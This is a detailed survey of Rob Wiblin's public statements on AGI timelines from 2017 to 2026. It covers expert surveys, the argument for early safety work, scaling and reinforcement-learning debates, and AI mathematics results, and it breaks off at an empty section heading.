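# Rob Wiblin's publicly stated expectations about AGI timelines

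## What a timeline forecast is, and what Wiblin said in the late 2010s

Rob Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which features long interviews about large global problems and how people might use their careers to work on them. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours researches which careers do the most good and advises people choosing one. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Wiblin studied genetics and economics at the Australian National University, worked as a research economist for Australian government agencies, and served as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was Director of Research at 80,000 Hours when the podcast began in June 2017. Artificial intelligence was then one of several subjects on the show, which 80,000 Hours now describes as a place for conversations about AI. Luisa Rodriguez and Zershaaneh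 Qureshi now host it with him.

Since at least 2017, Wiblin has written and talked about when AI might match or surpass people. Comparing his statements over time takes care because the milestone changed. In the 2010s the discussion was mostly about machines that could do human work in general. The dates he gave in 2026 are for the full automation of AI research, which is a narrower milestone.

### What a date is a date for

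In this field, a timeline is a person's expectation of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and a "shorter" timeline puts it sooner. A usable forecast also needs a probability. Someone who says "2050" might mean even odds or near certainty by that year, and the same person's dates for those two probabilities can be decades apart. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) addressed this by asking each respondent when the chance of a certain kind of machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Among the highly cited AI researchers who replied, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

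The kind of machine being forecast matters just as much. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Wiblin (2017) gave nearly that definition in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, the podcast's first episode. AI may be able to do most of these tasks long before it can do the hardest ones. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant.

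Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted the term in 2016, and Karnofsky explained why in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enough to qualify while lacking many other human abilities. Transformative AI could therefore arrive well before AGI. It could also arrive after AGI, if AGI were at first too expensive to use widely.

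Fully automated AI research and development means AI systems doing all the work of improving AI. They could reach this milestone without being able to perform surgery or drive a truck. People care about it mainly because it might lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. If the loop runs fast, AI would be able to do all other tasks soon afterward, but that could take many more years if experiments, chips or data slow the loop down.

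Researchers have long disagreed about how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching high-level machine intelligence. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed them, the median highly cited researcher gave a 5% chance of this happening within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. Participants at conferences on general AI gave 15% and 90%.

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, 21% of those contacted. They gave even odds that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, but the figure rose to 120 years when the question was about every *occupation*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, discussed the gap with Wiblin in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *How well can we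 actually predict the future?* (2018). She pointed out that occupations ought to be a subset of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be the later one. She tentatively suggested that the occupation question had first asked people to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and that thinking about a whole job brought to mind difficulties that "tasks" did not.

### The 2017 article

Wiblin's main written statement from this period is *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), the 80,000 Hours guide to AI as a career problem, which the website American Security Today reposted in full. The byline is his, but he wrote as "we" throughout, and the estimates are the organisation's. Some of the thinking was older than the article, since 80,000 Hours had already told readers in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) that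 many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities "sometime during this century".

Wiblin opened his case with AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later. Some experts had expected this to take at least another decade. He then asked whether general machine intelligence was still far away and answered "Maybe, but maybe not", adding that past attempts to predict technology had often missed badly. He took his figures from one group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 100 most-cited living researchers, 29 of whom replied. He wrote that more than half of them gave a greater than 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a greater than 10% chance by 2024.

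That is a fair summary of the medians, with small slips. Wiblin called the group computer science researchers, but Müller and Bostrom drew it from a ranking of authors in artificial intelligence. A median of 2050 also means that half the respondents put the chance at 50% *or more* by then. The medians leave out anyone who ticked "never", though only 7 of the 170 people in the whole survey did so at the 50% mark.

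The numbers may not be reliable. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the survey because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on general AI. Wiblin avoided that problem by using only the 29, but this left him with a very small sample. People who took the question seriously may also have been more likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was in another of the survey's groups, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the highly cited researchers who had not replied and got two more answers, both earlier than the group's average, but this settles very little. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception", and they did not present the results as well-founded predictions.

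Wiblin based his argument on a figure he took from "the surveys of computer scientists", a chance of "perhaps around 10%" that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, which from 2017 means 2027 to 2037. This looks cautious compared with the median answers, which gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points passes 30% in 2037. The mean year for a 10% chance was 2034, later than the median because a few people named very distant years, and much closer to Wiblin's figure. In 2016, Karnofsky had given a similar estimate for transformative AI, at least 10% within 20 years. He thought the survey respondents had mostly answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long conversations with a few machine learning researchers.

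### The insurance argument and the "too early" objection

Wiblin argued that a significant and growing share of the relevant experts were worried, so it was prudent to make some effort in case they were right. His argument did not depend on AI being near, or even likely to be near. He compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down. He called it a relief that there was no consensus that smarter-than-human AI was coming soon and would be dangerous.

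In the article, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%. It estimated that doubling the effort on the problem would cut that risk by around a hundredth, which would remove between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Wiblin put worldwide spending on the problem at $9 million for 2017, with fewer than 100 people working on it directly. Doubling that would be a small expense if the catastrophe could be as bad as human extinction. The estimated reduction of a hundredth is a guess, however, and the conclusion depends on it as much as on any belief about timelines.

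The comparison with insurance is imperfect because a fire policy pays out whenever the fire comes, while safety research done now may be obsolete before anyone needs it. If human-level AI is hundreds of years away, its builders may use methods that have nothing in common with today's. Wiblin raised this objection himself, under the heading that it might be too early to work on the problem.

He first replied that a 10% chance of a fast scenario was enough to make it worth starting "just in case". He then argued that an early start would make sense even if everyone knew that human-level AI was at least 50 years off, because nobody knew how hard it would be to control such a system. The solution might require a series of insights, each building on the one before, and such work is hard to speed up by adding people at the end. If researchers already had enough of the insights, they could rush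 to complete the rest once the nature of AI became clear. Early work could also set up infrastructure for later action, even if the research itself had no direct use.

The reply therefore depended only partly on the date. A reader who put the chance of human-level AI by 2037 at 2% could still accept the point about insights that come in sequence. Readers had most reason to reject the whole reply if they expected AI to come both late and from entirely different methods, because then the work would not be urgent and little of the accumulated knowledge would still be useful.

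### What Wiblin said in interviews

On the podcast, Wiblin mostly asked questions. He gave no year of his own for AGI when he talked to Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei in 2017, or when he discussed the survey results with Grace in 2018.

Wiblin asked Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whether he was trying to predict what would happen and when. Brundage, who also offered no dates, answered that confident prediction was very difficult and that he was trying to understand what was plausible.

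In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Wiblin interviewed Amodei, a safety researcher at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei was sure that AGI would come eventually and said he would continue his research until it did, "whenever that is". He made his own version of the insurance argument, saying that installing a fire alarm is right even if the smoke turns out to be from a barbecue.

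Wiblin asked Amodei whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner, and Amodei found it hard to say. More time seemed good for safety, he said, but the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case delay would only postpone the final rush. Wiblin compared this to someone who will write an essay the night before it is due, so the deadline hardly matters. If safety research works that way, the 2017 article's case for starting early is somewhat weaker.

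Wiblin's own view was clearer on how fast a very capable AI could change things once it existed. Drawing on his training in economics, he gave the example of an AI trying to understand recessions. He said it might make conceptual breakthroughs, but even an excellent mind could learn only so much, because economic data arrive at a limited rate and one cannot really run experiments. This is a reason to expect a gap between the arrival of AGI and its effects.

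Wiblin discussed timelines most in his conversation with Grace. He described a feedback loop that people in AI safety expected, in which an AI that is good at programming AIs makes itself smarter and so better at programming. He noticed that the surveyed researchers did not seem to share that expectation, since some of their answers put decades between AI that excels at AI research and AI that can cheaply automate every task. Of the researchers asked directly whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, 29% gave it more than a 60% chance.

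Wiblin also said that "we're pretty skeptical" of the researchers' answers about the long-term development of AI, and suggested putting more stock in their views of the next five or ten years. This is in some tension with the previous year's article, which took its 10% from long-term answers of this kind. Grace gave him a further reason for doubt. People who were given a probability and asked for a year named dates about ten years earlier than people who were given a year and asked for a probability. Müller and Bostrom had asked the first way. The answers have also changed since then. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues found that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. These problems make "perhaps around 10%" a loose figure, but they don't defeat the insurance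 argument, which needs only a chance that is not negligible.

Grace told Wiblin that for much of the recorded period, the median public prediction put human-level AI roughly 30 years away, though the very earliest predictions were shorter. Wiblin asked whether this pattern, often joked about at forecasters' expense, could simply be rational. Grace thought it could be, for someone who knew nothing about what was going on. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%, the median arrival date is always 30 years away, however long one has already waited. The same assumption gives about a 21% chance within ten years and 37% within twenty. A forecaster whose median was always 30 years away would therefore have had more reason to take precautions than the article's 10% suggested.

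Wiblin was more willing to judge near-term developments. Google had recently demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones businesses to book tables and haircuts, and he thought it was "perhaps actually not that far off" being a basic telephone operator. The surveyed researchers had predicted that AI would be able to do that job in less than ten years.

Later in 2018 Wiblin interviewed Paul Christiano, another OpenAI safety researcher. 80,000 Hours' list of topics for the episode included the decade in which listeners should expect human labour to become obsolete, and what that should mean for their savings. This is yet another milestone, closer to the 120-year question about occupations than to AGI, and the list does not include a forecast from either man.

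## His reactions to language models from 2020 to 2025

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that learned to write fluent text by predicting the next word. It released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By August 2023 Wiblin had recorded about eight interviews on AI in which he tried to hold back his own opinions, so Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him about those opinions. They published the conversation 18 months later in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), among excerpts from other episodes. His mentions of 2027 and 2040 in it therefore date from 2023. In a new introduction, he said he wouldn't say all of it now but was surprised how solid it still felt.

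### ChatGPT and the summer of 2023

Wiblin told Rodriguez that when he first met the abstract arguments about intelligence and evolution, in 2009 or 2010, he accepted the basic idea that AI would be a massive deal. He knew nothing about neural networks then. He conceded that people who prefer to reason from actual systems might find such an early conclusion suspicious.

Wiblin gave more time to AI after ChatGPT was released. He had done fewer interviews on the topic than he might have because it frightened him, but now he felt he couldn't put them off. The pace of progress got him down for a couple of months, but he decided against signing that year's open letter calling for a pause, he recalled in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

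Wiblin took the models' abilities seriously from early on. In late 2022 he discussed with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, the objection that a language model only predicts the next word. Wiblin pointed out that the best way for him to predict Ngo's next word might be to study machine learning, so prediction could involve understanding. He made the same point to Rodriguez, saying that a model understands a lamp, at least in a functional sense, if it can work out what happens when someone presses the switch.

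### How soon he expected AGI in 2023

Rodriguez asked Wiblin whether he thought intelligence was fairly easy to create. He said he had no strong view and that little depended on it, because the answer only changed the date. People who think it is easy are worried in 2027, he said, and those who think it is hard are worried in 2040. If he had to guess, he would put it "on the easier end".

He gave no probability for either year and didn't define the milestone beyond human-level intelligence, so this is much weaker than a forecast of AGI in 2027. It is still a large change from the 2017 article, which gave a chance of perhaps 10% by some point between 2027 and 2037. Six years later he treated nearly the same period as the ordinary range and leaned toward its start.

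One of his reasons was that evolution, a blind process, had produced human intelligence, so people could probably reproduce it once they had chips with enough components. Rodriguez found this a bit hand-wavy and noted that evolution had taken a long time. Wiblin agreed that evolution might have found clever mechanisms that engineers would not discover for years.

Wiblin said that sceptics listed what ChatGPT got wrong, while people who expected AGI soon looked at how much had improved since GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He sided with the second group and guessed that the failures had fallen by roughly 80% in two years. Another fall of that size would leave 4% of the original failures, but the last ones may also be the hardest to fix. He said progress might level off, but he wouldn't count on it.

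Wiblin was much surer that people would build AI agents (systems that pursue goals over time without constant supervision) than he was about when they would do so. He mentioned 2027, 2030 and 2035 as dates a listener might doubt, then set the timing aside. He thought it was "absolutely crazy" to deny that anyone would ever build agents, because they would be useful, some scientists would want the glory of making them, and armies would need machines that could act faster than a person could check.

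He was calmer about what would follow. Earlier in 2023 he had told Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, that much depended on whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and that he didn't know how to settle this. Cotra guessed that AI would go from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months. By August Wiblin thought this rise could be very rapid but would probably take "years or decades". He credited a colleague, Ben Hilton, with showing him that he had sometimes imagined what a godlike machine would do and mistakenly expected the same of the first AGI.

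He had also changed his mind about mass layoffs. Earlier in the year he had entertained the idea that ChatGPT would cause them, but by August he no longer expected them in the next couple of years. He thought people would still have to work out how to fit the models into each business and check the results. Cheaper programming might also lead firms to want more software, which would protect programmers' jobs. He expected this to change once AI could manage its own adoption, perhaps in five or ten years, and admitted that his answer might sound like a cop-out. He said AGI would probably have arrived by the time a model could replace a company's senior managers.

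### Forecasts he passed on

In the conversation, Wiblin recalled hearing Carl Shulman, a researcher who has often written about advanced AI, argue on another podcast that AGI would come either quite soon or not for a while. The computation used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year for a decade, and the cost of the largest training run had grown two- or threefold a year. At that rate the cost rises a hundredfold in four to seven years, which no economy can sustain for long. As Wiblin recalled the argument, the limit would come in the late 2020s, when one training run would cost 1% or perhaps 10% of GDP. If AGI had not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year would fall.

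The argument explains why the chance of AGI might be concentrated in a few years, but it doesn't give a probability. Someone who thinks AGI needs far more computation than the economy can buy could accept every step and still expect a long wait. Wiblin called it the most interesting new argument he had come across that year, and he used a version of it again in 2026.

He also described an unnamed senior researcher at an AI company who had reportedly said for about 15 years that very general AI would surpass people in 2027. Wiblin thought things looked "kind of on track". When Rodriguez said the researcher seemed to have got the forecast right, Wiblin answered that it could be off by ten years.

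### His own use of AI

Most of Wiblin's statements about his own use of these models are later recollections. In July 2026 he said that three or four years earlier (around the time of ChatGPT's release), he couldn't find a productive use for AI and it was mostly a toy for him. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin 2026), an episode he recorded in January 2026, he said that he had still struggled to find practical uses at the end of 2024. By the time of the recording, he was using AI for hours a day to learn things faster and get through drudge work.

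He said these things while arguing that AI had become useful, so he had some reason to remember the early models as worse than they were. But the recollections fit his remark to Rodriguez in August 2023 that he suspected 80,000 Hours would need years to adopt many uses of AI that already made sense in theory.

In January 2026, Wiblin said he was one of the people who "got super excited" about reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering. They suddenly seemed able to do many things that earlier models had failed at badly. Wiblin was struggling to find a use for AI at the time, so he was evidently responding to what the models could do on hard problems. The enthusiasm faded in 2025, when their skill at mathematics and coding did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight.

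### The mathematics prediction

In July 2026 Wiblin recalled that "a year or two ago" he had posted on Twitter that a real renaissance in AI mathematics might be near. That puts the post between about mid-2024 and mid-2025, when reasoning models were new. He did not quote the post or mention a deadline, and "might" could mean almost any probability, so the prediction can only be judged loosely. On 3 July 2026 he judged that the renaissance had not come, "at least not yet".

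There was already a case for the opposite view. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) found no "world-beating breakthrough" but reported that some AI results were on a par with work in professional journals. Nature described how Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

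On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced a bigger result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that a distance occurring unusually often became the unit. The number of pairs then grows as *n* to a power slightly above 1, but that power falls toward 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements in which the power stays above a fixed number greater than 1, which mathematician Will Sawin showed could be 1.014.

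Wiblin found it "very unclear" whether this was a reason to expect AGI sooner. He already expected models to become superhuman at mathematics, because companies train them on it and a computer can often check the answers, and he was a little surprised that they hadn't done more. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used on open problems to get this one success. OpenAI did publish the model's success rate on the unit distance problem at different levels of computation, but those figures don't include the computation used in failed attempts at other problems.

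### The test of insight

Wiblin said he would change his mind if models began to show big flashes of insight in their reasoning, suddenly seeing a whole problem differently and making a breakthrough nobody had made before. As far as he knew, this had basically never happened. He acknowledged that people rarely solve mathematical problems this way either. Such flashes would impress him because companies don't directly train models to have them, so they might reflect a deeper understanding that could carry over to AI research.

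This last step is weaker than it looks, because training that rewards correct answers also rewards whatever thinking leads to them, including a sudden change of perspective. A model could learn to have insights in mathematics and still lack them in fields where nobody can check the answer.

The best evidence on his test was already public in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, where Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain and assess the proof. Erdős's grid can be treated as a set of numbers in a particular number system. Mathematicians trying to generalise it would naturally choose another system, keep it fixed and take more and more points. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system they choose, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The model instead used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems while keeping a fixed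 set of prime numbers.

One line of the model's reasoning comes close to what Wiblin asked for. After noting that the algebraic description of a good arrangement might be enormously complicated, the model wrote that this was maybe "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The number theorist Arul Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through a vast number of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically toward the proof. He calls the proof very human and extremely ingenious.

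Wiblin described the same process as a methodical elimination of dead ends, and comments from several of the mathematicians support him. Thomas Bloom credits superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Timothy Gowers was relieved that the result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say this had happened. He guessed that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof. The central idea was not entirely new, since Jacob Tsimerman had considered number systems of increasing complexity himself but found the approach daunting.

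The published record doesn't show how suddenly the idea came. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning in place of the original. A summary can show that the model changed its approach, but it may make a slow change look abrupt or leave out false starts. The evidence casts doubt on "basically never", but it does not clearly show the flash that Wiblin described.

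### The results that followed

Wiblin's verdict that the renaissance had not come was already out of date when he published it on 4 August. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, a newsletter essay (Alberto, 2026), describes the results of the preceding weeks. On 10 July, a public OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in about an hour. On 20 July, news came that Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results and said the computation needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. That figure weakens Wiblin's worry that such successes might depend on enormous hidden spending, although it may not include failed attempts on other problems.

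In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and according to Scientific American the proof shows they can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. OpenAI certified the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematician Matt Baker (2026) complained in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that every time he was ready to write about AI and his field, something massive happened. By any ordinary meaning of the word, the renaissance had arrived, one to two years after Wiblin's post.

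It is harder to say whether these results involved the kind of insight he wanted. Alberto reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found its Jacobian counterexample by brute force, but a method other than brute force need not involve a flash of insight. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the model behind the August results was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Wiblin's test is also about how a model reaches an idea, which a finished proof does not show, so the unit distance reasoning remains closer to what he asked for than the later proofs.

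There is also a dispute over whose idea the Navier–Stokes result was. OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made theirs, according to Quanta Magazine. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster had spent months on his proof. He alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge had used on a related problem, which OpenAI denies. By his account, as summarised in Scientific American, OpenAI's model took their result further. If he is right, at least part of the crucial insight came from outside the model. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Even a rumour like that helps, because people can learn from it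 which problems are worth a large effort.

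## The January 2026 forecast and its reasons

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded on 29 January 2026 and published on 10 February, Wiblin gave dates for fully automated AI research and development. He would be "pretty shocked" if it arrived in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, but only with surprising breakthroughs or faster progress than he was seeing. By 2029 or 2030 it began to feel plausible to him, if current trends continued and no major new obstacle appeared. He also saw "a very real chance" of a much longer and slower course. In July Wiblin recalled saying that this could last until the mid-2030s, but in January he gave no date for it.

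He gave no probabilities either. His show notes list Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033, down from about 25% and 50% at the beginning of 2025. Wiblin's wording fits these revised numbers, but it would also fit considerably higher or lower ones.

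Most of the episode was about why other people's forecasts had moved. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had led many in the industry to expect AGI sooner. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. That spring a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research completely in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. Wiblin noted that even they expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than the scenario depicts. In the second half of 2025 expectations swung back, and people came to expect AGI later than they had before reasoning models came out.

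### Skills that did not spread

Companies train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever it did when it succeeded. Mathematics and coding suit this method well. Enthusiasts hoped the resulting skills would carry over to work that is harder to check, just as training earlier models to follow instructions had improved their responses to almost everything users asked for.

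This time the skills did not spread to practical tasks such as booking a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had basically ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

New agents from Anthropic seemed to be changing the situation as Wiblin recorded the episode. He argued that if they succeeded, it would be because Anthropic had trained them specifically on such tasks. If every kind of work needs its own training, the date for automating a whole research lab depends on how much of the lab's work companies can turn into training exercises.

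### Longer thinking

Reasoning models improved on their predecessors both by reasoning better and by spending far longer on each question, and outsiders found it hard to separate the two effects. Spending longer is called inference scaling, and a company pays for it again with every question. Wiblin said that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from longer thinking. He relied on the philosopher Toby Ord, a past guest, for this figure.

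The figure comes from Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and read off how well it would do with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any advantage at that length to better reasoning and the rest of the gain to longer thinking. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, 6 from better reasoning and 28 from writing up to 30 times as much. Longer thinking therefore produced 82% of the gain on those problems, compared with 92% on a mock mathematics competition exam and 63% on a test of difficult science questions.

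"More than two-thirds" is a fair summary of the average, although one of the three tests falls slightly short. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had compared the same two models and attributed only about half of the gain to longer thinking. They measured better reasoning by turning off the newer model's thinking, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to better reasoning came from extra length.

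Wiblin argued that companies couldn't repeat this jump soon. They could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. In Ord's data, each equal gain in score required multiplying the length of the answer, so each gain took more computation than the one before.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

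Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, which they pay for once, during training. Wiblin cited Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might use computation only one-millionth as efficiently as pre-training, the older method of training models to predict the next word.

Ord made that estimate in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), and it is about information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model finds out the correct next token (a word or part of a word) after every prediction. This gives it up to 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits later, when it can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a million tokens while working on a long programming task and then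 find out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries this many bits:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is at most 1, when *p* is 50%, and about 0.47 when *p* is 90%. One bit per million tokens is one three-millionth of three bits per token.

The estimate of a millionth applies only to very long tasks. The same arithmetic gives about one in 30,000 for the first reasoning models, which wrote roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt. The estimate is also an upper limit on how much a model could learn, and may not reflect how much it actually learns or how useful that information is. Ord pointed out that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always relevant to a task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. Wiblin left out these qualifications when he called the figure an estimate of "compute efficiency".

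He also said that the world lacked the chips to scale up reinforcement learning another thousandfold. A different estimate, in Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, supports this more directly. It uses OpenAI's charts for o1, in which a hundred times more thinking raised the model's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more. Such increases were worth making while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. By July 2025, however, the AI company xAI appeared to be using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning means 5.5 times as much computation for the whole training run.

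In a February update to the text version, published by 80,000 Hours (2026), Wiblin wrote that the one-millionth estimate was based on thin data from o1 and o3 and might exaggerate the problem. He relied on Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), but that article makes this criticism of a different estimate, the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord had read off charts with no numbers on one axis.

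The update also reported a more important objection from several AI researchers, who had argued that reinforcement learning was valuable mainly because it let models do things they couldn't do at all before. Older models almost always failed at programming tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they thought, while newer ones could often manage tasks of several hours. Reinforcement learning can be worth its cost even if each attempt teaches very little, as long as no cheaper method teaches the same skills.

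### Learning on the job, and the rest of the research

Wiblin also raised some older worries that had become more prominent during 2025. People learn a job from a few examples and keep getting better at it for months, whereas AI models soon stop improving. He had seen little progress on this problem, known as continual learning, and thought it might be one reason why models impressed people in demonstrations without changing most workplaces much.

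Two other worries concerned automating AI research. Much of the work at an AI company is not software engineering, so even free and instant code might speed up research only modestly. If programming took half of the researchers' time, for example, doing it instantly would at most double their pace. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company where AI writes 90% of the code may need all that help just to keep up its old pace.

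After going through the technical reasons, Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in them. AI companies had first scaled up pre-training, then moved on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models more helpful, and then to longer thinking and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each method had run into diminishing returns, but the companies had always found another. He said "the fundamental unknown" was whether they would do so again.

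This doubt is serious because his technical reasons show only that particular methods will become less productive, which implies slower AI progress only if nothing replaces them. In February he suggested that companies might not need a big new method, since many small improvements in data, algorithms and tools could add up to a large one.

### The forecasts he cited

Wiblin reported that at the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031, and that a year later they expected it in November 2033. He called this a delay of two and a half years (the dates are two years and four months apart) and thought the change reflected the mood in the industry fairly well.

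He also said that the *AI 2027* team had added one to two years to their timelines after accounting for how much harder improvements become to find. This was part of a larger revision in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved the team's estimate for fully automated coding three to five years later. About two of the five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point, because of diminishing returns and a lower estimate of how much the AI systems of the next few years would help.

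The group's members adjust the model's results to make their own forecasts, which appear in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. In spring 2026, both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

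Wiblin ended with AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that even "long" timelines had become short. By his account of her article, the well-known sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it ever came, and now thought it was about ten years away. Wiblin said that Ord and many moderates inside the leading companies expected much the same. He thought two years was nowhere near enough to prepare for such a technology and that ten wasn't comfortable either.

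These are better evidence for his account of the mood than for his own dates, because none of them is a forecast of fully automated AI research.

### Why he called 2028 to 2032 make-or-break

Wiblin thought AI companies might develop AGI or self-improving AI between 2028 and 2032, or else face a considerably longer wait. His reason was that the industry had grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses, and could not do that forever. This was a fuller version of the argument he had heard from Carl Shulman by 2023.

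Wiblin expected that at current growth rates AI would be using a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by 2032. An example with invented numbers shows why such growth would have to slow. If AI used a tenth of the world's chips, and its use doubled every year while chip production grew by a fifth, it would use 77% of all chips after four years. In the fifth year it would need more than the world makes. From then on its supply could grow only as fast as production, by a fifth a year.

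Money might also become a problem, because the next step up could be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors would hesitate to pay for it unless they were already convinced that AI would replace human labour on a massive scale. If AGI had not arrived by 2032, Wiblin thought it would almost certainly still come, but more slowly, as companies built more chip factories and made better chips.

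The argument helps explain how he could find 2029 plausible and also take much slower progress seriously. But it covers only the inputs to AI development. Better algorithms could keep progress fast with the same number of chips, although researchers also need chips to test those algorithms.

### His case against the view that AI had stalled

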